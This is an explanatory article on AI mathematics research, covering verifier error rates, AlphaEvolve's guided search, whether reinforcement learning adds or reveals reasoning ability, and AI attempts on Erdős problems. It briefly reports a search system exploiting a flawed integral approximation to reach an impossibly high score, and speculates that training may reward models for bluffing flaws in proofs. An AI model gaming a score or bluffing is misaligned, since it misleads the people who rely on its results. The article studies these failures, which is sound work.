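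Some of a larger budget also has to go to checking solutions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites a 2025 estimate that, for a total budget $C$, the best number of solutions grows as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks on each solution as $C^{0.39}$. A budget 100 times larger would therefore be best used to generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each about six times as often. The cost can still be modest for open problems. Quanta Magazine reports that a DeepMind team estimated that trying its agent on Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

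### What verifiers can and cannot catch

Even a small error rate in the verifier limits what repeated sampling can do. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. If someone keeps sampling until it accepts something, the chance that the accepted solution is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p=0.5\%$ and $f=1\%$, this comes to 33%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so making more of them does not improve the figure. Using a better verifier does, and reducing $f$ to 0.01% raises it to 98%. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits Stroebl and colleagues with showing that verifier errors limit the gains from resampling. Running a verifier with $f=1\%$ twice would achieve the 0.01% rate only if its mistakes on the two runs were independent. If it makes the same mistakes both times, $f$ stays at 1%.

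For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare each output with the expected one. This catches crashes and wrong outputs on those inputs, but a program that fails only on an empty list will pass if no test includes one. The Codex exercises had an average of 7.7 tests each.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on programs that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, some of those programs failed, in some cases because the problem allowed several answers and the tests accepted only one. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. Repeated sampling makes this worse, because each of 250 attempts is a chance for a wrong program to pass by luck. However, the overall results were similar when Brown and colleagues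 left those issues out. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), answer checkers in maths also often accept only some of the valid responses.

A numerical check works when the solution is an object that a program can measure. For example, given the positions of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions, a program can compute the distances to show that they all touch a central one without overlapping. The same check cannot show that 594 spheres are impossible, because that is a claim about every arrangement.

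Numerical checks also involve approximations, which a search can exploit. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues saw this happen with AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In one early experiment, they scored functions by approximating an integral, and the system always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation to get an impossibly high score. On another problem, they weighed a fast check that rounds its numbers against a slower one that uses exact fractions.

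Lean is a programming language in which people write out a theorem and every step of its proof. Its proof checker confirms that each step follows from axioms and established results. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem as written is almost certainly true. The checker can't check whether the theorem as written is the one mathematicians meant, or whether somebody has already proved it, so a person still has to check both.

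The bigger practical obstacle is translating a proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, AlphaProof, to translate a proof about a construction in three dimensions. This worked only because Lean's library already contained everything the proof relied on. A related proof in four dimensions used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

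Most proofs are written only in ordinary language. The easiest way to check such a proof is to give it to a fresh copy of the model, as Liam Price does with the Erdős problems. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, and he and Barreto find mathematicians to do it.

Aletheia, the harness that Feng and colleagues built around Deep Think, automates this kind of loop. One part writes a solution, a second looks for flaws and a third revises, until the second approves the solution or the attempts run out. They found that a separate check catches flaws that the model overlooked while writing. They suggest that the model's own earlier text may mislead it, or that training may reward bluffing.

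Separate checking also lets the system report that it failed to solve a problem. Aletheia returned answers to fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. A mathematician with limited time may well prefer such a system to one that always answers.

A fresh copy of the model can still miss the same errors as the first. One step in an Aletheia output relied on a "classical result" attributed to a real 1976 paper that does not contain it. More checking helps only up to a point. The method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits a solution into pieces, has a model propose errors in each piece, and then has a model check every proposed error up to 30 times. Training cut the compute needed to reject 58% of wrong solutions by a factor of almost four, but the other 42% still got through.

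### Guided search

Independent attempts don't build on each other's partial progress. Suppose a solution needs ten improvements and the model has one chance in ten of getting each of them right. A single attempt gets all ten right at once one time in ten billion. A search that can recognise each improvement, keep it and build on it needs about a hundred attempts on average.

AlphaEvolve searches in this way. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and Georgiev and colleagues describe it, the process has four steps:

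1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate a score.
2. The software puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, and a language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best programs join the collection, and the process returns to step 2.

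If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, its whole collection might soon be variations on one mediocre idea. It can avoid this by evolving several groups of programs separately, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues asked for programs that search for a solution within a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, rather than programs that produce one directly. A single call to the language model could then start a search that used little compute to go through millions of candidates.

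Repeated sampling and search can cost very little. On one problem, running the cheapest language model many times beat the best published result for a few dollars. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its output tokens cost about a thirtieth as much. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing cheap and expensive models sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, possibly because the weaker models contributed different ideas.

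### Where AlphaEvolve succeeded and failed

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open, and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. It raised the number of spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. It also packed 11 unit cubes into a cube with sides of about 2.895, down from the previous record of about 2.912.

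One of the improvements shows how hard it is to know when a search has reached its limit. The best known lower bound on a constant that is at most 1 was 0.889, and a quick AlphaEvolve run raised it to 0.896. Two other researchers then reached 0.902 with a gradient-based method. In response, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It found that gradient methods worked well and eventually reached 0.961. Judging AlphaEvolve by the quick run would have missed most of this improvement.

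On other problems, AlphaEvolve fell well short of known results. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the goal is a long sequence of $+1$s and $-1$s in which, for every spacing $d$, the running total of the entries at positions $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on stays between $-2$ and $2$. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 entries. AlphaEvolve reached 200 without help, and 380 after a hint about what kind of sequence to try. On a problem that compares how many different sums and differences a set of whole numbers can produce, it reached about 1.21 in a few hours, while a known construction gives 1.2715. It also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but those conjectures may be true, so this is little evidence about its ability.

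AlphaEvolve also needed a hint to improve a bound on sets of numbers called difference bases. It set a new record only after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction. In general, it did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Some of its records have since been beaten. On another problem, about sums and differences, it raised a bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians later reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the older ones.

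Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. It also needs a score that improves gradually, because a verdict of right or wrong doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to succeeding.

### Is the ability the model's or the system's?

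If it takes 10,000 attempts and a verifier to get one correct proof, it is debatable whether the model can prove the theorem.

The argument for attributing the ability to the model is that the verifier adds very little information. Picking one candidate out of 10,000 adds at most $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13, bits. A proof of a few pages contains thousands of bits even after compression, so nearly all of it must have come from the model. If the candidates were typed at random, finding a proof would take so many attempts that the selection would supply practically all of it. On this view, the ability belongs to the model as long as the selection contributes only a small part of the result.

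The case for crediting the system is that a model's one correct proof in 10,000 attempts is no use to anybody if the model cannot tell which one it is. A user of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 98% of the MATH problems right with an answer key to pick out correct attempts, but about 41% without one. The argument about bits is also weaker for guided search, where the evaluator gives feedback over thousands of rounds and runs much of the search. People also contribute. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

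The overhang formula falls between these two. It measures a model's success with a feasible method and budget, so it includes a harness and a verifier that people could actually use, but not a perfect verifier that nobody has. A score therefore has to come with a description of the procedure. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly notes that scores from repeated sampling and from other ways of using computation do not measure the same thing, even with the same number of attempts.

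Researchers can also find out what each part contributes by changing it and keeping the rest the same. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source search loop that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, which suggests that much of the success comes from the general method rather than anything special in DeepMind's version. Feng and colleagues mention a hand-built harness that could bring GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 to gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad. The harness made the difference there, though all three models were already able to benefit from it. In AlphaEvolve, a better language model succeeded on the harder problem after a cheap one had failed in the same loop, so the difference came from the model. The person writing the prompt can also make the difference, as when one hint took the discrepancy sequence from 200 entries to 380.

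## Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or adds them

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts, tools and repeated sampling, and much of the recent improvement in how models reason comes from it. A model trained this way often solves problems that its base model failed. If the base model would have written the same solution once in a few hundred attempts, the ability was latent and training only made it reliable. If the base model would practically never have written it, training added an ability.

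The answer also affects forecasts. If training only makes rare successes common, sampling a base model many times can show roughly what its trained version will do routinely, but if training adds abilities, sampling will miss some of them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate fundamental and unresolved.

### Why training might only reveal

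Most studies on this question use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a verifier marks them right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of the solutions that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others.

If every solution in the group fails, they all have the average score, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model succeeds 0.01% of the time, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight solutions will contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most need new reasoning. The survey cites a proof that this family of algorithms can't make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer.

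The proof is less conclusive than it seems, because a model's chance of writing a correct answer is rarely exactly zero. A model also uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on problems it can solve may improve its chances on others. Only experiments can show whether that happens, and how much.

### Comparing the two models as k grows

Researchers usually draw many samples from both models on the same problems and compare pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, as $k$ grows.

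Suppose that on each attempt, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 70 problems, a 1% chance on another 20 and no chance on the last 10. Training raises the 5% to 80% but reduces the 1% to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that worked on the 70 problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 56% and the base model 3.7%. With more attempts, the trained model can't get past 70%, and the base model overtakes it at about 45 attempts. At 256 attempts, the base model solves about 88%.

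When the curves cross like this, the base model solves more problems at that budget. The trained model might still solve some that the base model never does. The totals don't show which problems each model solves, so researchers also need to compare the models problem by problem.

### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their maths models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with one from Llama. They used six maths benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and two that combine maths with pictures. The largest $k$ was 128 on most of the bigger maths sets and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. The starting models for the programming and picture benchmarks had already received some post-training.

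The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of quantitative problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Even trained models that led by nearly 30 points with one attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

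The problem-by-problem comparison gave a similar result. On the AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. These answers were about as probable as the ones the base model tends to write, which suggests that training had not led to unfamiliar reasoning. This check covered only two problems.

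The experiments with different training algorithms are less one-sided. On 821 held-out competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and models trained with six different algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model. These results are closer to a tie than to a consistent win for the base model. Longer training did widen the base model's lead in pass@256. Between 150 and 450 training steps, the trained model's score with one attempt on the 821 problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

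Yue and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation, fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher than its base model at every $k$ they tried. This shows that the test can detect a broad gain when there is one, which makes the other results more informative.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's single-attempt score from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. For the larger model, the base version scored 68.3% with 256 attempts and the trained version 66.8%.

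*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model from before that training solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The problems were not very far beyond its ability, though, since a single sampled attempt was right 23.5% of the time.

### Similar gains without training

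If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's likely solutions even likelier, a different way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Where $p(x)$ is the probability the base model gives to a whole answer $x$, they aimed to draw answers with probability

$$p_{\text{power}}(x) \propto p(x)^4.$$

An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

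Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose the first token can be A, which leads to one whole answer with a probability of 40%, or B, which leads to three whole answers with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens favours B, by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers favours A, by 0.16 to 0.12. Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one strong line of reasoning over one that leads to several weak ones.

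Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the old and new versions. It does this ten times before the model starts the next block. The method needs no verifier and no training, but uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

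These are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores with one final answer per question. HumanEval is a set of programming exercises written to test Codex, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
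| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from training. A low temperature alone achieved 67% of that gain, so most of what training seemed to add was available by changing one setting.

The method did much worse on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues used it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, their smaller base model scored 9.6% and 13.8%, no real improvement on always taking the most probable token. After reinforcement learning, the model scored about 23% in both years. Part of the problem was that more of the answers broke off or repeated themselves. It seems that the base model's most probable solutions to hard problems are often wrong, and that sharpening makes them even more probable.

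Zhang and colleagues then looked for what training had changed. They had the smaller base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

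Another habit of the trained model is writing "Wait", but using fixed rules to add the word made the base model much worse. One rule cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed help to make the right choice at the right moment. In an answer of about 6,000 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 choices, although many only changed the wording.

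The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, about six percentage points more than either model alone, though its lead over the base model could be luck. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training created solutions the base model could not reach, because the mixture's results don't show what either model can do alone.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

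One reply is that most experiments stop training too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and report solutions that the base model did not reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that reasoning improved modestly after longer training, but learning the answer format had a much larger effect.

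This seems to conflict with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose model lost coverage as training went on. But more training may reduce coverage with their recipe and increase it with a different one. When they had the model write 32 solutions per problem during training instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly at large $k$, although the base model still overtook it.

Another reply is that short maths problems are a poor test of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who the director is. If it can search only once per attempt, it cannot look up both facts, however many attempts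 it gets.

On 100 questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of searching and 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 and the original 77. The models did about equally well with few attempts, and the gap grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the usual result in maths. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training questions reduced the number solved to 73, so the gain did not come simply from seeing those questions.

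The evidence for a gain is moderate. The trained model solved five questions that the original model had failed and failed one that the original had solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in five. On another 100 questions, which needed two independent searches, the split was again five to one. Chance alone would produce a combined split at least as lopsided about one time in 25. But 64 failures on a question rule out only success rates above about 5%, so the original model might have solved some of the questions that only the trained model solved if it had been given a few hundred attempts.

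*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) used a much larger number of attempts. Wei Deng trained Mathstral-7B, a maths model from the French company Mistral, on prompts that each contained a problem and a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. Copying that solution was useless, so the model had to work out its own answer in an unfamiliar context. The test prompts contained no wrong solutions.

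At 1,024 attempts, Deng's method raised Mathstral's score from 58.4% to 72.6% on the 2025 AIME and from 62.7% to 71.7% on the 2026 AIME. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the drafts reached 66.9% on the 2025 exam and 61.6% on the 2026 exam. On the 2024 AIME, Deng's method lowered the score from 72.3% to 68.3%. Deng suspects that one of the models had seen the 2024 problems in training, but has not confirmed it.

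The size of the gain depends on the prompt. With the prompt format used for the trained model, the base model scored 64.2% on the 2025 problems, which cuts the improvement from 14 points to 8. Each year has only 30 problems, and the improvement comes mostly from large gains on some of them. Still, the trained model solved 13 problems from 2025 and 2026 that the base model had failed 4,096 times each. If the solutions are sound, these are the clearest candidates for new abilities.

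### Right answers by luck

Most of those solutions are not sound. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. That is about what Mathstral scored before training. Models don't guess every number equally often, and Mathstral solved some problems easily and others never, but a score like this could include many lucky guesses.

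Deng had two other language models judge the reasoning behind 239 correct answers to problems that some models in the study solved and others did not. In 231 cases, the answer depended on a serious mistake. One solution to a probability question added 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 to get 7/18 instead of 4/18, but still ended with the right number. Only two of the 13 newly solved problems had any solution that was valid or nearly valid.

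One of the two problems is to count the divisors of $17017^{17}$ that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The base model never got it right in 4,096 attempts. The trained model got it right 74 times, and the judges found the reasoning fully rigorous in five of those. Five successes in 4,096 attempts is a rate of about 0.12%, and the base model's true rate could be as high as about 0.07% even though it had no successes. Training may have added the ability, or it may have somewhat raised a very small probability of success. Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced a few rigorous solutions to this problem, so the drafts were not essential.

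Luck may also inflate the base models' scores in the studies that suggest reinforcement learning reveals abilities rather than adding them. In 16 attempts at a problem, the smaller base model that Zhang and colleagues used gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. A model that gives more varied answers is more likely to get the right one by chance, which could partly explain why base models catch up with trained ones on the AIME.

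Guessing probably does not account for all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the GSM8K problems it solved least often, and for 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer was reached by valid reasoning. For the AIME, they first removed questions that the model could sometimes get right without showing any working. Among the hardest remaining problems it had solved, five of the six clear cases had at least one answer reached by valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern as the maths, and programs are difficult to get right by guessing because they have to pass a set of tests.

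These checks conflict with Deng's less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues counted problems with at least one valid solution, while Deng counted individual answers. A problem with one valid solution and thirty lucky ones would therefore pass Yue's check, even though thirty of its 31 answers would fail Deng's. Deng also used a different and apparently weaker base model. Either way, someone has to check the reasoning before a pass@k curve for short numerical answers can show what a model can do.

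### Possible in principle and usable in practice

Suppose training raises a model's chance of success at a task from 0.01% to 50% per attempt. With unlimited attempts, both versions of the model are certain to succeed eventually, so in principle training has added no new ability.

In practice, reinforcement learning has added almost all of the ability. The base model needs 6,931 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance. The trained model needs one attempt for an even chance and seven for a 99% chance. If each attempt costs ten cents, a success costs $1,000 on average before training and 20 cents after it.

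Someone also has to identify the correct solutions. If a verifier accepted every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones, about 99% of the solutions it accepted from the base model would be wrong, compared with about 1% of those from the trained model.

The difference is even greater when the task is one step in a longer project. If the project needs ten such steps in a row and nobody can check them until the end, the trained model completes it about once in 1,000 attempts and the base model once in $10^{40}$, which no budget could cover. If a verifier can check each step, the base model needs about 100,000 attempts in total, which a well-funded group could afford. So training that only makes single steps more reliable can still make whole projects feasible for the first time, especially when intermediate steps are hard to check.

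The definition of a capability overhang depends on what is feasible, so an ability that succeeds in 0.01% of attempts can be latent for a user with a proof checker and $1,000 to spend, but out of reach for someone who has to read every solution personally.

### How much of the dispute is about facts

The two camps agree that reinforcement learning makes models much more likely to succeed in one attempt, and that in standard maths experiments most of this advantage disappears with enough attempts. Zhai and colleagues, who conclude that training teaches new capabilities, also say it works by shifting the model towards strategies it already had.

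They disagree about whether longer training, practice with tools or changes to the training prompts can produce sound solutions that the base model would not find with the same large number of attempts. Some results suggest they can, but the gains involve few problems, and Deng's mostly disappear when someone checks the reasoning. For short maths problems and ordinary training, most of the ability was probably already latent in the base model, but there is too little evidence to decide about long tasks with tools.

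It is also unclear how far these results apply to the most capable models, since the largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models with up to 120 billion parameters can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though they may succeed only rarely. It does not compare them with versions trained by reinforcement learning.

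The rest of the dispute is about what "latent" means. Zhai and colleagues define a model's boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that set includes nearly every problem with a solution short enough to write down, so training could add almost nothing. If "latent" instead means that users could have got the result at a price they would pay, training adds a great deal. Neither reading is wrong, but a claim that an ability was "already there" means little without the number of attempts it would have taken and a way to tell which attempt was right.

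## How researchers find groups of problems that AI can solve

Training and repeated sampling both make a model more likely to solve a given problem. Users can also get more solutions from an unchanged model by giving it different problems, which changes the set of tasks $T$ in the overhang formula. This works because a model's success rate varies greatly between problems, and people often cannot tell in advance which ones it can solve.

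### Trying every problem on a list

If a model gets k attempts at each problem on a list, the expected number it solves is the sum of its pass@k over those problems. Suppose the list has 700 problems, and on each attempt the model has a 50% chance of solving any of 14 easy ones and a 0.01% chance of solving any of the other 686. One attempt at every problem solves about seven. Spending the same 700 attempts on a single hard problem gives only a 7% chance of solving it. Researchers don't need to know beforehand which 14 are easy, because they try every problem.

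A second round would solve three or four more, and after five rounds nearly all of the 14 would be solved. The model's success rate on the remaining problems would then be about 0.01%, even though the model had not changed. Success rates on a list of open problems therefore depend as much on who has already tried the problems as on the model.

The method also needs a cheap way to check hundreds of answers, most of them wrong.

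### The Erdős problems website

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Some became famous and others were forgotten. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom started collecting them for his own use in early 2023 and put a couple of hundred online. He hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult, interesting problems. In effect, this would sort the problems by difficulty, and AI has since done part of that sorting.

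Between January 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved, in some cases because someone had found or verified an old proof. Bloom added a comment function in August 2025, and a community formed that discussed proofs and looked for earlier ones. By 31 October the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports on using that model in research.

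AI companies began using the list in early 2026. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that Erdős's questions had been scattered over more than 1,000 papers, and that the companies realised a single collection could serve as a benchmark. Bloom was surprised that most of the early results came from hobbyists and undergraduates with public models, not from companies with more advanced internal ones. One plausible reason is that many people can try more of the problems than a small team can.

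Checking solutions also became easier. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, so that a proof checker can verify any proposed solution. The collection includes several hundred statements from Bloom's site and problems from other lists, such as the Kourovka Notebook, which covers unsolved questions in group theory.

### What the solved problems have in common

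Bloom wrote *FrontierMath Erdős* with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI. The paper describes many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular. It adds that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly calls the solutions of January 2026 low-hanging fruit.

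Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other fields. Lean's library covers some of these fields well, which makes proofs in them easier to check.

Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who commented on the prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, suggests that a famous problem can also stay unsolved because its reputation for difficulty keeps people from looking at it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed.

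Obscurity and neglect don't explain every case. Adamczewski and Bloom name three problems solved by AI that were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers: numbers 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183.

These common features come from looking at successes, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the problems that AI failed to solve are also in number theory and combinatorics, and many are obscure. Researchers would need to compare success rates on obscure and famous problems to find out whether the obscure ones are easier for AI, and that requires a record of the failures.

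### Google DeepMind tries 700 problems

The first large attempt to go through the whole list took a week. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave Aletheia, Google DeepMind's harness for mathematical research, the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's own checking step approved 212 answers. The team's mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of these as right or wrong:

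| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not what Erdős meant to ask | 50 |
| Correct and to the point | 13 |

More than two thirds of these 200 answers were wrong, although Aletheia had approved them, whereas more than 82% of its answers to PhD-level exercises had been correct. The checking step may have been no worse on the Erdős problems, though. The published figures for the exercises imply that it approved wrong answers to about a fifth of those that Aletheia had not solved. It also approved wrong answers to about a fifth of the Erdős problems that Aletheia had not answered correctly (137 of roughly 640). Wrong answers outnumbered right ones among the approved answers to the Erdős problems because Aletheia produced technically correct answers to only 9% of those problems, compared with about half of the exercises.

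The 50 technically correct answers that didn't address the intended question came from flawed or ambiguous problem statements. Some statements had lost a condition in copying, and others used a term with two accepted meanings. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a non-trivial question exactly as Erdős had printed it. A proof checker would have accepted the solution, but outside experts found that Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

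Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 useful answers by how new they were. Two solved a whole problem for the first time, as far as the team could tell, and three solved part of one. For another three, Aletheia worked out a solution that the team later found in print. For the other five, it pointed to a published solution. The team at first counted nine new solutions but reduced this to five as they found more earlier work. Quanta Magazine later counted four new solutions and nine old ones, possibly because one more had turned up in print.

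Five new results from 700 problems is a rate of 0.7%, and the two complete solutions are 0.3%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include literature searches, and the 700 include problems that somebody had already solved.

The team's experts thought that none of the five new results was worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises. Feng and colleagues concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". This is good evidence of a modest overhang, because the model could already solve these problems and nobody had asked it to.

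### 353 formal statements

A second Google DeepMind team used Lean to check its proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements from Bloom's site that were then in Formal Conjectures. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proofs in Lean and revise them using the proof checker's error messages. They share a pool of partial proofs and can hand smaller steps to AlphaProof. The search stopped after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof.

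AlphaProof Nexus proved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. Two of the nine concerned questions from 1970. The collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants, so several statements can belong to one problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were clearly resolved.

The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Many conjectures about number sequences may have had little attention, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the system is better at that kind of mathematics.

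Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested how much the elaborate design had mattered by rerunning the nine solved statements with a basic agent, which consisted only of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Lean checker working in a loop. The basic agent proved all nine, though the full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones. Smaller Gemini models in the same loop proved none of them.

This suggests that the ability came mainly from the language model and that much of the harness was unnecessary. A tester with the basic agent could have found the same nine solutions by trying the same list. The comparison used only statements that the full system had already solved, so it cannot show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344.

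### What a solution costs

Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost of solving a problem as "a few hundred dollars". They measured it by running their agents again on the nine solved statements and adding up the cost of the successful runs. The figure leaves out the cost of the 344 failures, and they acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was itself a significant expense.

The paper doesn't give the total cost of the sweep, so the cost per solution can only be estimated. The system tried about 39 statements for each one it proved. If the average run cost $300, the sweep cost about $106,000, or about $11,800 per solution. The true cost may well be higher, because failed runs continued to the 3,000-round limit while successful ones stopped early.

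Cost per success is also undefined when a system never solves a problem. *h1* (2026) uses the same measure for a later system tested on some of the same problems. All 16 of the system's attempts at problem 125 ended in errors, so it has no cost per success for that problem, however much the attempts cost.

### A list of harder problems

Bloom has criticised using his whole list as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The resulting set has 68 conjectures, written in Lean. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard by then.

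Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

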